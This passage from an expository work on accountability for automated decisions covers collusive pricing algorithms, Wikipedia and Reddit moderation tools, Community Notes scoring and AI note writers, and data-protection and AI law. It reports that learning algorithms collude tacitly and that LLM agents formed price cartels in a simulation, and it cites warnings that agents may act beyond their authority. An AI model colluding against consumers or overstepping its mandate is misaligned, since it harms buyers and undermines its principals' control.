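Suppose two market makers trade the same share, and each morning each firm's algorithm chooses a gap of 2 or 3 pence between its buying and selling prices. Investors trade 10,000 shares a day with whichever firm has the smaller gap, or 5,000 with each if the gaps are equal. For simplicity, the gap is the firm's profit on each share.

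| Gaps chosen | First firm earns | Second firm earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both 2p | £100 | £100 |
| Both 3p | £150 | £150 |
| First 2p, second 3p | £200 | £0 |

An algorithm that considered only today's profit would choose 2 pence, because this earns more whatever the other firm does. But an algorithm that learns by trial and error over many days may learn that dropping to 2 pence can lose money overall. Suppose both firms are at 3 pence and the first drops to 2, earning an extra £50 that day. If the second firm's algorithm responds by choosing 2 pence for the next two days, the first firm earns £50 less on each of them than it did when both were at 3 pence, so it loses £50 overall. After enough experience, both algorithms may stay at 3 pence. Investors then pay £100 a day more than they would at 2 pence, although the firms have never communicated and no programmer intended this.

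Economists have seen similar behaviour in simulations. In 2020, Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello reported that simple learning algorithms, competing as sellers, came to charge more than the competitive price. The algorithms punished price cuts for a while, then gradually returned to high prices. Dou, Goldstein and Ji later studied simulated financial markets and found that trading algorithms could also reach a collusive result without the threat of punishment. An algorithm might try an aggressive strategy, do badly by chance and wrongly learn to avoid it. If all the algorithms make this mistake, they all compete less.

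These simulations are much simpler than a real exchange, where there are more competitors and conditions may change before an algorithm has time to learn. They show that unintended collusion is possible, but not how often it happens.

The usual safeguards might not detect two programs that keep prices high by adjusting to each other's prices. A gap of 3 pence is within any sensible limit, and nothing happens suddenly enough to prompt someone to use the kill function. Competition law in the United States and Europe mainly prohibits agreements between firms, and it is doubtful whether two such programs have made one. The test from the Quoine case depends on what the programmer knew, so it would be of little help if the programmer never expected the high prices.

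This looks like the situation that Matthias described, but the firms still bear much of the responsibility. Before using its algorithm, a firm can run it against a copy of itself and against simpler competitors, and see what happens when one of them cuts its price. If the firm finds retaliation and uses the algorithm anyway, it can be blamed for that choice. Now that the risk is well known among economists, a firm that never ran the test should at least have to explain why.

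Suppose a firm tests its algorithm carefully and finds nothing, but the algorithm learns to collude only when it meets a particular competitor. The firm could not have discovered this alone, because it has no access to the competitor's program. This creates a real but limited responsibility gap, since nobody may be to blame for the first months of high prices and investors may have no one to claim their money back from.

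A regulator or an exchange is better placed to find the problem, because it can see both firms' orders. It can use algorithm identifiers to pick out everything the two algorithms did over several months and check whether one reliably punishes the other's price cuts. It could also ask one firm to suspend its algorithm for a week and see whether the gap narrows. Once the regulator has shown the firms what their algorithms are doing, they can no longer plead ignorance if they leave the algorithms unchanged.

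AI agents built on language models may leave different evidence. In Andon Labs' simulated vending business, for example, agents arranged price cartels in written messages. A court can interpret a message proposing a fixed price much more easily than a table of learned numbers, although an agent's written reasoning may not accurately describe how it reached its decision. FINRA, which supervises American brokers, warned in its 2026 oversight report that AI agents might act without human approval or beyond the authority their users meant to give them, and that multi-step reasoning could make their actions difficult to trace. A broker that lets an agent place orders is still subject to the market access rule, so it needs limits that the agent cannot change and a person who can disconnect it.

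## Community tools for moderation, fact-checking and allocation

In many online communities, volunteers write the rules and run the software that applies them, which may remove their own posts. Unlike trading firms, these communities don't pay the people who run their software, and regulators can't fine them when their controls fail.

In the benefits office, the supplier, the caseworker and the claimant are different people with different interests. A volunteer moderator may supply a tool, use it and be subject to its decisions in the same week, so she is likely to know what it is for and to notice when it fails. But a community can't order her to work longer hours, and it can usually do no worse to her than take away her permissions. Members are also unequal, since someone whose first post is removed had no say in the rule used to remove it and may leave without finding out whom to ask.

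### Wikipedia's bots

On Wikipedia, a bot is a program that edits pages without anyone approving each edit. The English-language edition's bot policy requires approval for each task a bot performs. As of May 2024, the operator had to post a public request describing the task and showing that other editors wanted it done. A member of the Bot Approvals Group, a panel of volunteers accepted by the community, usually allowed a short trial. The operator reviewed the trial edits and repaired any mistakes, other editors commented, and the group approved or declined the task.

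A bot's approval covers only a narrow task. A bot that archives old discussions for one group of editors can change its timing without a new request, but its operator should probably submit one before it archives another group's discussions. Bots generally may not correct spelling unsupervised, because nobody could foresee every case in which an odd spelling is right. Bots that undo vandalism make mistakes, but the community can allow them if it accepts an error rate in advance. Agreeing on the rate beforehand makes it harder for an operator to excuse any failure later as a normal bug.

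The bot's user page must identify its operator, who is responsible for its edits and must repair any damage if it malfunctions. She must also answer questions in a place open to people without an account. Administrators can block a bot that goes beyond its approval. This comes close to accountability as Bovens defines it, since other editors can question the operator, judge her answers and stop the bot. Unlike the caseworker in the benefits office, she can also change the program she answers for.

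The arrangement depends on enough editors taking part. According to the policy, agreements among a few people on a quiet page have often caused controversy once the wider community noticed them.

The most useful rule for coherence lets editors request a re-examination of a bot's approval when the community no longer supports its task, even if the bot's behaviour has not changed since it was approved. Small adjustments need no review, which leaves the same gap as Canada's exemption for routine maintenance. However, Wikipedia's public edit history would help a reviewer find out when a bot's behaviour changed.

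### Scores and thresholds

Volunteers also need help deciding which edits to check. Halfaker and Geiger (2019), in *ORES*, estimate that reviewing the 290,000 edits saved each day across all language editions of Wikipedia would take 483 hours, even at ten edits a minute. Reviewing only the tenth that a model rates most suspicious would take about 48 hours. Their system, ORES, estimates the probability that an edit is damaging.

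Someone then has to choose a threshold, the probability of damage above which a tool flags an edit. In one test on 19,445 edits to the English edition, ORES identified 412 of the 743 damaging edits, but also flagged 713 good ones. A lower threshold would catch more damage and flag more good edits. Developers who use ORES can set their own threshold, so a bot that reverts edits by itself can use a very high one, while a tool for human reviewers can use a lower one. Choosing a threshold partly means deciding which mistakes matter most, which a community is well placed to do. It also takes some statistical knowledge, and *PreCall* (2019) points out that the volunteers who build these tools are often self-taught programmers without expertise in machine learning.

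Editors can request a model and help label its training examples, but the ORES team must approve every model before it goes into service. The team includes paid staff of the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia. Halfaker and Geiger acknowledge that the team has acted as a stronger gatekeeper than they first intended.

### How flags change moderators' decisions

Moderators often judge an edit partly by who made it. Unregistered editors, whom Wikipedia identified by their internet addresses, are more likely to break the rules. Moderators may therefore examine their edits closely and undo some good ones, while overlooking bad edits by registered members. A flag could help by drawing attention to the edit itself. TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2020), in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, tested this with an interface that marks edits as "maybe", "likely" or "very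 likely" damaging, depending on which of three thresholds their ORES scores pass.

Edits that score just above the threshold for flagging should be about as good as those that score just below it, so if moderators revert many more of the flagged edits, the flag is probably the reason. TeBlunthuis and colleagues compared edits on either side of such thresholds in 23 language editions of Wikipedia between January 2019 and March 2020. They counted an edit as reverted if someone other than the original editor undid it within 48 hours.

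The flags made a large difference. At the "maybe damaging" threshold, the chance of a revert rose from less than 6% to about 17%. At the "likely damaging" threshold, it rose from about 25% to 47%. The estimates for different groups of editors were:

| Flag | Editor | Reverted just below threshold | Reverted just above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maybe damaging | Unregistered | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| Maybe damaging | Registered | 4.6% | 14.3% |
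| Likely damaging | Unregistered | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| Likely damaging | Registered | 15.5% | 44.5% |
| Maybe damaging | Registered, no user page | 5.6% | 18.1% |
| Maybe damaging | Registered, with user page | 4.0% | 7.4% |

At the "likely damaging" threshold, the gap between unregistered and registered editors fell from 18 percentage points to about 6 because moderators reverted many more edits by registered editors. Unregistered editors were also worse off once flagged. Whether the smaller gap is an improvement depends on whether the extra reverts were right.

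The flags had the opposite effect for registered editors without user pages (Wikipedia's profile pages), who are often newcomers. The "maybe damaging" flag widened the gap between them and other registered editors from less than 2 points to almost 11. TeBlunthuis and colleagues suggest that moderators may not have been especially suspicious of people without user pages to begin with, in which case the flags had no bias to correct. ORES is itself biased against these editors, though less than against unregistered editors.

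To estimate how often moderators were wrong, the researchers counted reverts that a third editor later undid. For unregistered editors, the share of such reverts fell from about 3.1% to 2.8% at the "likely damaging" threshold and from 3.3% to 2.9% at the "very likely" one. This is weak evidence that flags improve decisions, because a wrong revert is counted only if a third editor notices and undoes it, and that editor may hesitate to restore an edit the software has flagged as damaging.

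The flags do cause a problem for coherence. Two edits of nearly the same quality can have very different chances of survival because one scores slightly higher and crosses an arbitrary threshold. Automation bias need not be the cause, since moderators may judge flagged edits carefully and never open the others. TeBlunthuis and colleagues suggest learning from Huggle, a tool that ranks edits by how likely they are to be damaging. Moderators work down from the top, so attention should decline more gradually.

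### Reddit's rules before and after posting

Reddit is divided into communities called subreddits, each with its own volunteer moderators. Many moderators use AutoModerator, a program that acts on posts matching rules they have written. Jhaver, Birman and colleagues studied AutoModerator in *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation* (2019) by working as moderators for over a year and interviewing 16 others.

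MIT Technology Review's *Reddit’s automoderator is the future of the internet, and deeply imperfect* (2019) reported researchers' finding that the program saves time and may spare moderators some distressing material, but people still have to correct its mistakes. Suppose a moderator writes a rule that removes every post containing "free money". The rule catches many scams, but also removes a post asking whether such an offer is a scam. Someone has to notice the mistake, restore the post and refine the rule, and by then the scammers may have switched to "fr3e money".

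Jhaver and colleagues called for tools to audit the rules and for a better division of work between people and software. Before a moderator switches on a new rule, a simple audit would show her which of last month's posts it would have removed. Repeating the audit every few months would also reveal outdated rules.

When AutoModerator removes a post, it applies a rule that one of the subreddit's moderators wrote, perhaps years ago. But AutoModerator posts under its own name, so the user may reasonably conclude that a computer made the decision. This is the scapegoat barrier that Nissenbaum described. Wikipedia lowers the barrier by naming each bot's operator. A subreddit could do something similar by recording who wrote each rule and why, and by telling users where to appeal.

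Another approach is to advise people before they post. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) tested a Reddit feature that checks a draft against the community's rules and warns the author of problems. The randomised experiment covered 97,616 people who posted in 33 subreddits over 63 days. Post Guidance increased the number of posts that were still up after 72 hours and reduced the number of reports moderators had to review by hand. It also raised engagement with posts, which the researchers used as a measure of quality, and had no effect on how active authors were afterwards. It worked about as well for newcomers as for experienced members.

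The feature turns a sanction into decision support for the person writing the post. The experiment provides better evidence than the flagging study because it measured what happened with and without the tool. But it counted a post as successful if it stayed up, so it mostly showed that people can follow rules they see before posting. It did not test whether the rules were good. If a draft breaks a bad rule and the writer gives up, there is no removed post to appeal. Moderators could find such cases by recording which warnings most often make people abandon a draft.

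### How Community Notes chooses a note

Moderators on Wikipedia and Reddit can appeal to shared rules, but people may not agree on what counts as a correction to a political post. Community Notes, which began in 2021 on the social platform now called X, addresses this by looking for agreement between people who usually disagree. Volunteer contributors propose short notes that add context to a misleading post, and other contributors rate the notes helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0).

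The software then fits a model to all the ratings:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater term + note term + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint).

The rater term is high for people who rate most notes generously. The software estimates viewpoints from who tends to agree with whom. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, report that these estimates closely match political leaning, with negative values on the left and positive values on the right. If a note's viewpoint and a rater's viewpoint have the same sign, the last part of the formula raises the predicted rating. The note term is the approval that remains after the model accounts for generosity and shared viewpoint. X shows a note to everyone if its note term passes a threshold, which has long been 0.40 in X's documentation.

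Suppose the mean is 0.2, every rater term is 0, and raters have viewpoints of either +1 or −1. The first note has a note term of 0.5 and a viewpoint of 0, so its predicted rating is 0.7 from both sides. The second has a note term of 0.1 and a viewpoint of 0.6, so its predicted rating is 0.9 from the positive side and −0.3 from the negative side. The model is linear, so it can predict values outside the rating scale. If 90% of the raters come from the positive side, the second note has the higher average predicted rating, 0.78 against 0.70. X would still show only the first note, because its note term of 0.5 is above the threshold and the second note's 0.1 is not.

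A majority therefore cannot get a note shown simply by outnumbering the other side. But a true note may never appear if one side dislikes it. The model measures agreement across viewpoints, which is a useful sign of a note's quality but does not show that the note is true.

### Why a note's status changes

A note starts with the status "needs more ratings" and may later become "currently rated helpful" or "currently rated not helpful". Its status can change again as ratings arrive, until X locks it, generally two weeks after the author wrote the note.

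The number of ratings matters as well as their content. Li and Bakker explain that the software applies a fixed penalty that pulls each note term towards zero, and that a note with few ratings has too little data to overcome it. In a simplified version, suppose n people rate a note and their ratings exceed what the rest of the model predicts by an average of s. If the penalty has strength λ, the estimated note term is

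s × n / (n + λ).

With s = 0.5 and an invented λ of 2, the note term is 0.36 after 5 ratings and 0.42 after 10, so the note is hidden at first and shown later even though its average approval hasn't changed. If ten more ratings then bring the average s down to 0.4, the note term falls to 0.36 and the note is hidden again.

These changes are not harmful drift, but because of the penalty, two equally good notes can have different results if one is written late and attracts fewer readers. A reader who saw a note on Monday but not on Thursday also needs a way to find out why. X publishes the ratings and scoring code, so a patient outsider can work out the reason, but few readers will do this.

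### Notes written by AI

In September 2025, X began letting outside developers connect AI systems that propose notes. Human contributors still rate the notes. An AI writer must first pass checks on its 50 most recent notes, which test whether the links work, whether the language is abusive and whether the notes address the claim without adding opinion. After that, its daily limit depends on its hit rate. This is the number of helpful notes minus unhelpful ones, divided by all its notes that count. If 15 notes in 100 are helpful, 5 are unhelpful and 80 are undecided, the hit rate is 10% and the writer may submit 50 notes a day. A hit rate of 20% allows 500 a day.

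Li and Bakker built their own AI writer and ran it from November 2025 to January 2026. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 notes that people wrote on the same posts:

| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
| Shown to everyone | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Rated not helpful | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| "Good sources", in positive or mixed ratings | 58% | 51% |
| "Note not needed", in negative or mixed ratings | 37% | 26% |

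X showed fewer of the AI notes, but the comparison is unfair because AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came before the AI notes. Li and Bakker therefore recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then had a slightly higher average score, 0.21 against 0.18, though the difference in how many passed the threshold could be due to chance.

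They also report that AI notes received higher average ratings across the political spectrum, but the advantage was uneven. In one version of their analysis, neutral and left-leaning raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher on the scale from 0 to 1, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. This gap matters in a system that rewards agreement between the two sides. Another weakness, seen in the "not needed" ratings, is that the AI writer sometimes corrected jokes and opinions as if they were factual claims.

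A much larger AI writer belongs to X's owner, SpaceXAI. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work for the company, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that in June 2026 this AI wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed as helpful. Its notes took up only 22% of contributors' ratings. Helpful notes per day from all writers rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026.

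Miller and colleagues describe AI notes as an addition to human ones. Among posts with a helpful note, 42% had notes only from AI, which they take to mean that contributors saw no need for an alternative. But an early AI note might also discourage people from writing. For every 100 helpful notes a day before AI writers arrived, there are now 186. If the company's writer still produces 52% of them, everyone else, including other AI systems, produces about 89, so fewer human notes may be reaching readers than before. This estimate is rough because the 86% increase and the 52% share come from different months. Contributors may also have lost interest for other reasons, so the effect is worth investigating but not established.

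The AI writer also affects which posts get notes. It predicts which posts are likely to end up with a helpful note and skips most of the others. In the largest feed, this step removes 83% of posts. Of the posts on which people wrote a helpful note, the feed includes 73% before this step and 56% after it. The filtering saves raters' time, but the skipped posts may include those on which the two sides disagree most. The writer also deletes notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three or four ratings, so a few early raters can get a note deleted well before it receives the ten or so ratings it would in practice need to be shown.

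Notes serve as decision support for readers. Miller and colleagues cite a finding by Slaughter and colleagues that reposts of misleading posts fell by 46% after a note appeared. A full test of whether readers rely on notes appropriately would also measure how they respond when a note is wrong.

Responsibility for a wrong note is harder to assign. The AI writer drafted it, perhaps dozens of contributors rated it helpful, and the scoring software put it on the post. An AI writer whose notes do badly loses some of its daily limit, but its developer need not explain anything to anyone first. Wikipedia, by contrast, requires bot operators to respond to complaints and repair the damage. Notes written through Collaborative Notes, a feature X introduced in February 2026, have no single author to question. The company's AI model Grok drafts these notes and revises them in response to contributors'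 ratings and suggestions, according to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026).

### Voting on where food goes

Contributors to Community Notes decide which notes appear, but they did not choose the formula. In 2019, Min Kyung Lee and colleagues tried giving people that choice with WeBuildAI, a method for designing an algorithm collectively. They applied it to a service whose volunteers carry surplus food from donors to charities. Allocating each donation involves a judgment about fairness, because a nearby charity is easier to reach, but a distant one may serve poorer people or have waited longer for a delivery.

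Donors, volunteers, charities and the service's staff took part. Each participant built a model of their own priorities, partly by choosing between pairs of possible recipients. When a donation arrived, every model ranked the charities, and a Borda count combined the rankings by giving each charity more points the higher a model ranked it.

Suppose five models rank three charities, with 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third:

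| Models | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | North | East | South |
| Two | South | East | North |
| One | East | South | North |

East gets 6 points, South 5 and North 4. Only one model ranks East first, but none ranks it last. Like Community Notes, the method favours an option that different groups can accept, though it doesn't require the groups to agree.

Lee and colleagues reported that participants were confident the models represented their beliefs. They also found that participation made both the procedure and the distribution of food fairer, and that it exposed inconsistencies in how the service had been making decisions. *The Right to AI* (2025) concludes from WeBuildAI and another project that people are more willing to trust a tool if they understand how and why it uses certain data. It also warns that repeated consultation without visible results can tire people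 out.

It can be unclear who is responsible for the result of a vote, even a fair one. If a charity receives nothing for two months, each participant can truthfully say that theirs was only one model among many. The charity needs someone who can look into the case and change the rule. That is presumably the organisation that runs the service, because it chose to use the vote and can override or replace it. Participants share some responsibility for the priorities they expressed, but few could have foreseen how all the models would combine.

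The models also reflect what people thought when they built them. A volunteer who has left may still be voting through her model, while a charity that joined last month has no vote. To stay coherent, the service would have to ask participants from time to time whether they still agree with their models, and let new members build their own. Tiredness with consultation makes this difficult in practice.

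### When the owner can change the tool

A community can hold its own members to account and still have little power over the organisation that owns the servers. In 2014, the Wikimedia Foundation introduced "superprotect", a setting that let its staff lock pages so that even the volunteers' elected administrators could not edit them. The Foundation used it to stop administrators on the German Wikipedia from disabling a new image viewer. The volunteers had no formal authority over the Foundation, but it needed their work, and it removed the setting in 2015 after they protested.

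Reddit's moderators had less success in 2023, when they closed thousands of subreddits to protest planned charges for access to the company's data. The charges threatened many outside apps. Reddit exempted some moderation tools but kept the charges, and warned moderators that it could replace them if their communities stayed closed.

On X, SpaceXAI sets the scoring formula, the threshold and the rules for AI writers, and it also runs the largest AI writer. Miller and colleagues say that their writer has the same access and limits as any other. Anyone can check part of this claim against the published code. But the company could change the limits at any time, and contributors could not block the change without a forum that has power over the company.

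A reviewer can use the public code and data to test for coherence after an update, by running last month's ratings through both the old and the new code. Miller and colleagues paused updates to the AI writer's code, models and feeds for four weeks to measure a stable system, so its behaviour may well change from week to week at other times.

People can also build tools that a platform's owner does not control. *Power to the People?* (2022) mentions Turkopticon, where workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, review the employers who post there. Workers can do this even if Amazon provides no review system of its own, but the main penalty for an employer is a bad reputation.

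Volunteers usually put the most pressure on a company by stopping work, and the harder they are to replace, the more pressure this creates. AI can already write about half of the notes that X shows, so a strike by human writers would do less damage than before. X still needs people to rate the notes, but if it let AI systems do that too, contributors would lose most of their power over the company.

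## Automated decisions about people under the law

Contributors to Community Notes can quit if they dislike X's rules. A person who needs a benefit, a loan or a job has much less leverage, so several legal systems give people rights against organisations that make automated decisions about them. These laws roughly correspond to the three tests. Rights to information and to contest a decision give a claimant access to a forum. Requirements for human involvement are based on the assumption that a person will improve the decisions. Duties to keep records and monitor results concern coherence. But an organisation can meet many of these duties in form only, most easily by paying someone to confirm whatever the software recommends.

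### When a score is the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain its own safeguards.

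In *Case C‑634/21* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered whether a company could avoid Article 22 by calculating a score and leaving the decision to somebody else. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its customers made the decisions.

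The court disagreed. It interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's software did this automatically. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. When a lender "draws strongly" on a score, calculating the score is itself an automated decision, and Article 22 prohibits it unless an exception applies.

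The CJEU wanted to close a gap that would have left applicants with no explanation of their scores. On SCHUFA's view, the agency would not have to explain the score because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not explain it because it generally did not know how the agency had calculated it.

The judgment does not specify how strongly a lender must rely on a score. In the benefits office, Ruth refuses 95% of flagged claims, much like the German banks, so a court might treat the flag itself as the decision. This is less likely for Daniel, who refuses 60%. The court looked at the score's influence on the outcome, so it might not matter how carefully Ruth reads the files. It is also unclear how far the ruling applies to an office that runs its own program, since the court was concerned about a gap between separate organisations.

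### Meaningful involvement in Britain

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since amended it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The parallel provisions for law enforcement, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), now use the same test but cover only decisions with adverse effects. According to *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026), the changes took effect on 5 February 2026.

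The same Act made automated decisions easier to use. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* quotes the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), as saying that the law has moved from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Otherwise, an office may let software refuse claims if it tells claimants about the decisions, lets them respond and contest the outcome, and has a person review it on request.

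In the EU, a token human check may help an office avoid a prohibition, whereas in Britain it mostly helps the office avoid having to offer safeguards. An office could reasonably decide to admit that its refusals are automated and use its caseworkers' time to properly review the cases of people who object. However, Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, points out that many people lack the means or knowledge to ask for a review, and that those who do ask have already been harmed.

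The ICO published draft guidance on 31 March 2026. Its *What is ADM?* (2026) warns that if an organisation misidentifies the decision, it may look for human involvement at the wrong point. For example, if a hospital's software sorts patients by urgency and nobody meaningfully checks the order, the sorting is an automated decision, even though a doctor will presumably see each patient later.

The ICO also judges involvement decision by decision. *Meaningful human involvement*, part of its report on recruitment, describes a hiring manager who weighs up a successful candidate's score, profile and answers, but rejects another candidate with a click because the automated score is low. The first decision has meaningful human involvement and the second may have none, though the same manager made both with the same software. If the caseworker studies 20 difficult files and clicks through the other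 180, those 180 claimants should get the safeguards. Claimants can't tell which group they are in, so the office would have to record how she handled each file.

The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes human involvement, which happens while someone is making the decision, from human intervention, which a person can request afterwards. Neither may be a token gesture. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, employers must have someone who can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change it.

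This guidance could still change. Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment* expected a final version later in 2026, before a statutory code of practice. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) acknowledges evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. EPIC, an American privacy group, objects that the guidance covers an "extremely narrow" area because it leaves out systems that strongly influence a decision but leave a person some real part in making it.

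### Wagner's criteria and the two-minute file

Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control*, calls a process "quasi-automated" if a person rubber-stamps what the software produces. In one of his cases, a guard at the EU's border has an average of 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate, so the guard probably cannot also assess a computer's suggestion to search them. Yet the guard, not the software's developers, is personally liable for a wrongful search.

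Wagner proposes seven criteria for recognising such cases. The table applies them to the caseworker, combining details from earlier examples with a few new ones:

| Sign of quasi-automation | The caseworker |
|---|---|
| Little time | She has two minutes for a file that takes fifteen to read |
| Few qualifications for the task | She knows the benefit rules but not the program's weaknesses |
| Heavy personal liability | Her name is on the refusal, and the panel can discipline her |
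| Little support | She has nobody to consult about a doubtful flag |
| The person adapts to the system | The software sets the order and pace of her work |
| Missing information | Her screen shows the tax register's figure but not the payslip |
| Little authority, or little use of it | She may override a flag, but only with a written report |

She is close to a rubber stamp on every criterion. Wagner does not say how to weigh them, but time seems the most important here, since better training or more information on the screen would not help much in two minutes. The office would need roughly one more full-time caseworker to read every flagged file properly. If it thinks that is too expensive, it should stop saying that a person decides these claims.

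The last criterion can mislead. Wagner thinks that a person with real agency should regularly disagree with the machine, and that someone who very rarely does probably lacks it. Suppose the caseworker overrides 10 of the week's 200 flags. If one flag in twenty is wrong, that is the right number of overrides, but they may not be the ten wrong flags. A reviewer would have to check which flags she overrode. A target for overrides would be worse, because she could meet it by overriding flags at random.

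Wagner wants the legal rules for full automation to cover quasi-automation too, so that employers gain nothing by adding a powerless human. He also thinks that a person with little control should carry little liability. European aviation law already has a version of this idea, called "just culture", which protects front-line staff from punishment for actions in keeping with their training and experience, but not for gross negligence or wilful violations.

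### What the AI Act requires of overseers

The EU's AI Act approaches the problem through the design of the system. Article 14 covers "high-risk" AI systems, which include many that public authorities use to assess claims for benefits. It aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, as Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) note in *AI and Human Oversight*. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must supply it in a form that lets the people overseeing it do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

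- understand its capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice faults
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it safely, for example with a stop button.

These abilities cover much of what Sterz and colleagues mean by causal power and epistemic access. Under Article 26, the deployer (the organisation using the system) must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Constantino (2025) argues in *Accountable AI* that the two articles belong together, because a developer's override works only if the deployer appoints someone able to use it. The Act also requires technical documentation, automatic logs, and suitable levels of accuracy and robustness, which would help a reviewer test for coherence.

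The wording on automation bias is weak because the provider only has to enable overseers to remain aware of it. According to research that Green reviews, the bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the output. A provider could display a warning every morning to a caseworker who still has only two minutes per file. Her lack of time might breach the deployer's duty to provide support, but neither article expressly requires anyone to measure how many errors she catches.

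The high-risk duties do not apply yet. Most were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law known as the Omnibus postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as assessing benefit claims, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

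### Canada's impact levels

Canada's directive covers programs that only apply rules written entirely by people, which the AI Act does not, and it varies a department's duties according to a risk score. Before a federal department uses a system, it completes the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about the decision, the people affected, the data and the algorithm. Riskier answers add more points to the risk score. Other questions cover safeguards, such as consultation and data checks. If a department earns at least 80% of the points for safeguards, it deducts 15% from its risk score.

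The result, as a percentage of the maximum, places the system at one of four levels. As of April 2024, the main duties were roughly these:

| Level | Score | Likely impact | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Little or none, brief | Give a general explanation of common results |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term | Explain each refusal; get an expert review |
| III | 51–75% | High, hard to reverse | Also have a person make the final decision; get approval from the head of the department |
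| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible | Also get a second expert review and approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

This puts the most effort where a mistake would do the most harm, and publishing the assessments lets outsiders question the answers. But a department scores itself, and a small change in the score near a boundary can matter a great deal. For example, a system with a risk score of 58% is at level III. If the department earns enough points for safeguards, the score falls below 50% and the system moves to level II, where the software may decide alone. That is sensible if the safeguards work, but the questionnaire mainly records whether they exist.

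### Green's case against relying on oversight

Article 22, Canada's directive and many similar rules assume that a person can catch a system's mistakes. Green examined 41 policies on government algorithms. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, fourteen emphasised human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human input. He argues that all three approaches have the same two flaws.

First, people generally cannot do what the policies require. They tend to follow an algorithm's bad advice and override its good advice. Agencies buy an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, yet they ask the same staff to judge its predictions. Green thinks judging predictions is harder than making them unaided.

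The second problem is that human oversight makes bad systems look acceptable and shifts blame to front-line staff. In Detroit, police arrested a man after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a suspect. The software's vendors and the police chief blamed the officers. The chief said the technology had not failed, despite having admitted that it was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible than the officers, since they chose to use the software.

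Clyde (2021) makes a related objection in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*. He argues that an organisation with enough reviewers to justify every decision as their own would not need the software, because the reviewers could make the decisions themselves. This objection does not hold for the benefits office, which has to review only the 200 flagged claims out of 1,000. It does apply to an office that reviews everything but allows almost no time for it.

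Green proposes institutional oversight instead, in two stages. First, an agency would justify the algorithm in writing. It would have to show that the use crosses no "red line" (he would ban police facial recognition, for example), that the decision does not depend too heavily on individual discretion, and that the algorithm is trustworthy enough for what is at stake. If people will work with the algorithm, the agency would also need evidence that they can oversee it and that it improves their decisions. Developers might run experiments with laypeople first, then with practitioners, and the agency would keep monitoring the algorithm after launch. In the second stage, the public or a democratically accountable body would approve or reject the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, which city departments cannot use until the city council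 approves it.

Some of the evidence is less bleak than Green suggests. The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County noticed many wrong scores, and the later trial in Colorado found signs that a tool had helped. Other results, including those for bail judges, support him. This variation is a reason to test each arrangement before relying on it.

A more difficult objection is that Green places the burden of proof only on the new system. Green would leave decisions to people when the evidence for a combination is missing, yet few offices have tested how well their caseworkers decide unaided. If these caseworkers wrongly refuse one claim in ten, a long approval process for a better system also harms claimants. The agency should therefore measure existing decisions in the same experiment and require evidence for keeping the current process too.

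An agency may also have reasons other than accuracy to involve a person in a decision. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price, describes several roles for that person, including justifying the decision, protecting the dignity of the person affected and slowing the process down. An experiment that counted only correct decisions would not measure these benefits. But a caseworker with two minutes per file can hardly provide them, so an agency that relies on this argument should say which role she should play and give her enough time for it.

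Oversight rules do not have to shift blame onto junior staff. Article 26 of the AI Act requires the organisation to appoint capable overseers, which gives a court a reason to ask who set the time limit. Green's worry is more serious for laws that require a human decision but do not cover that person's working conditions.

### Robodebt's averages

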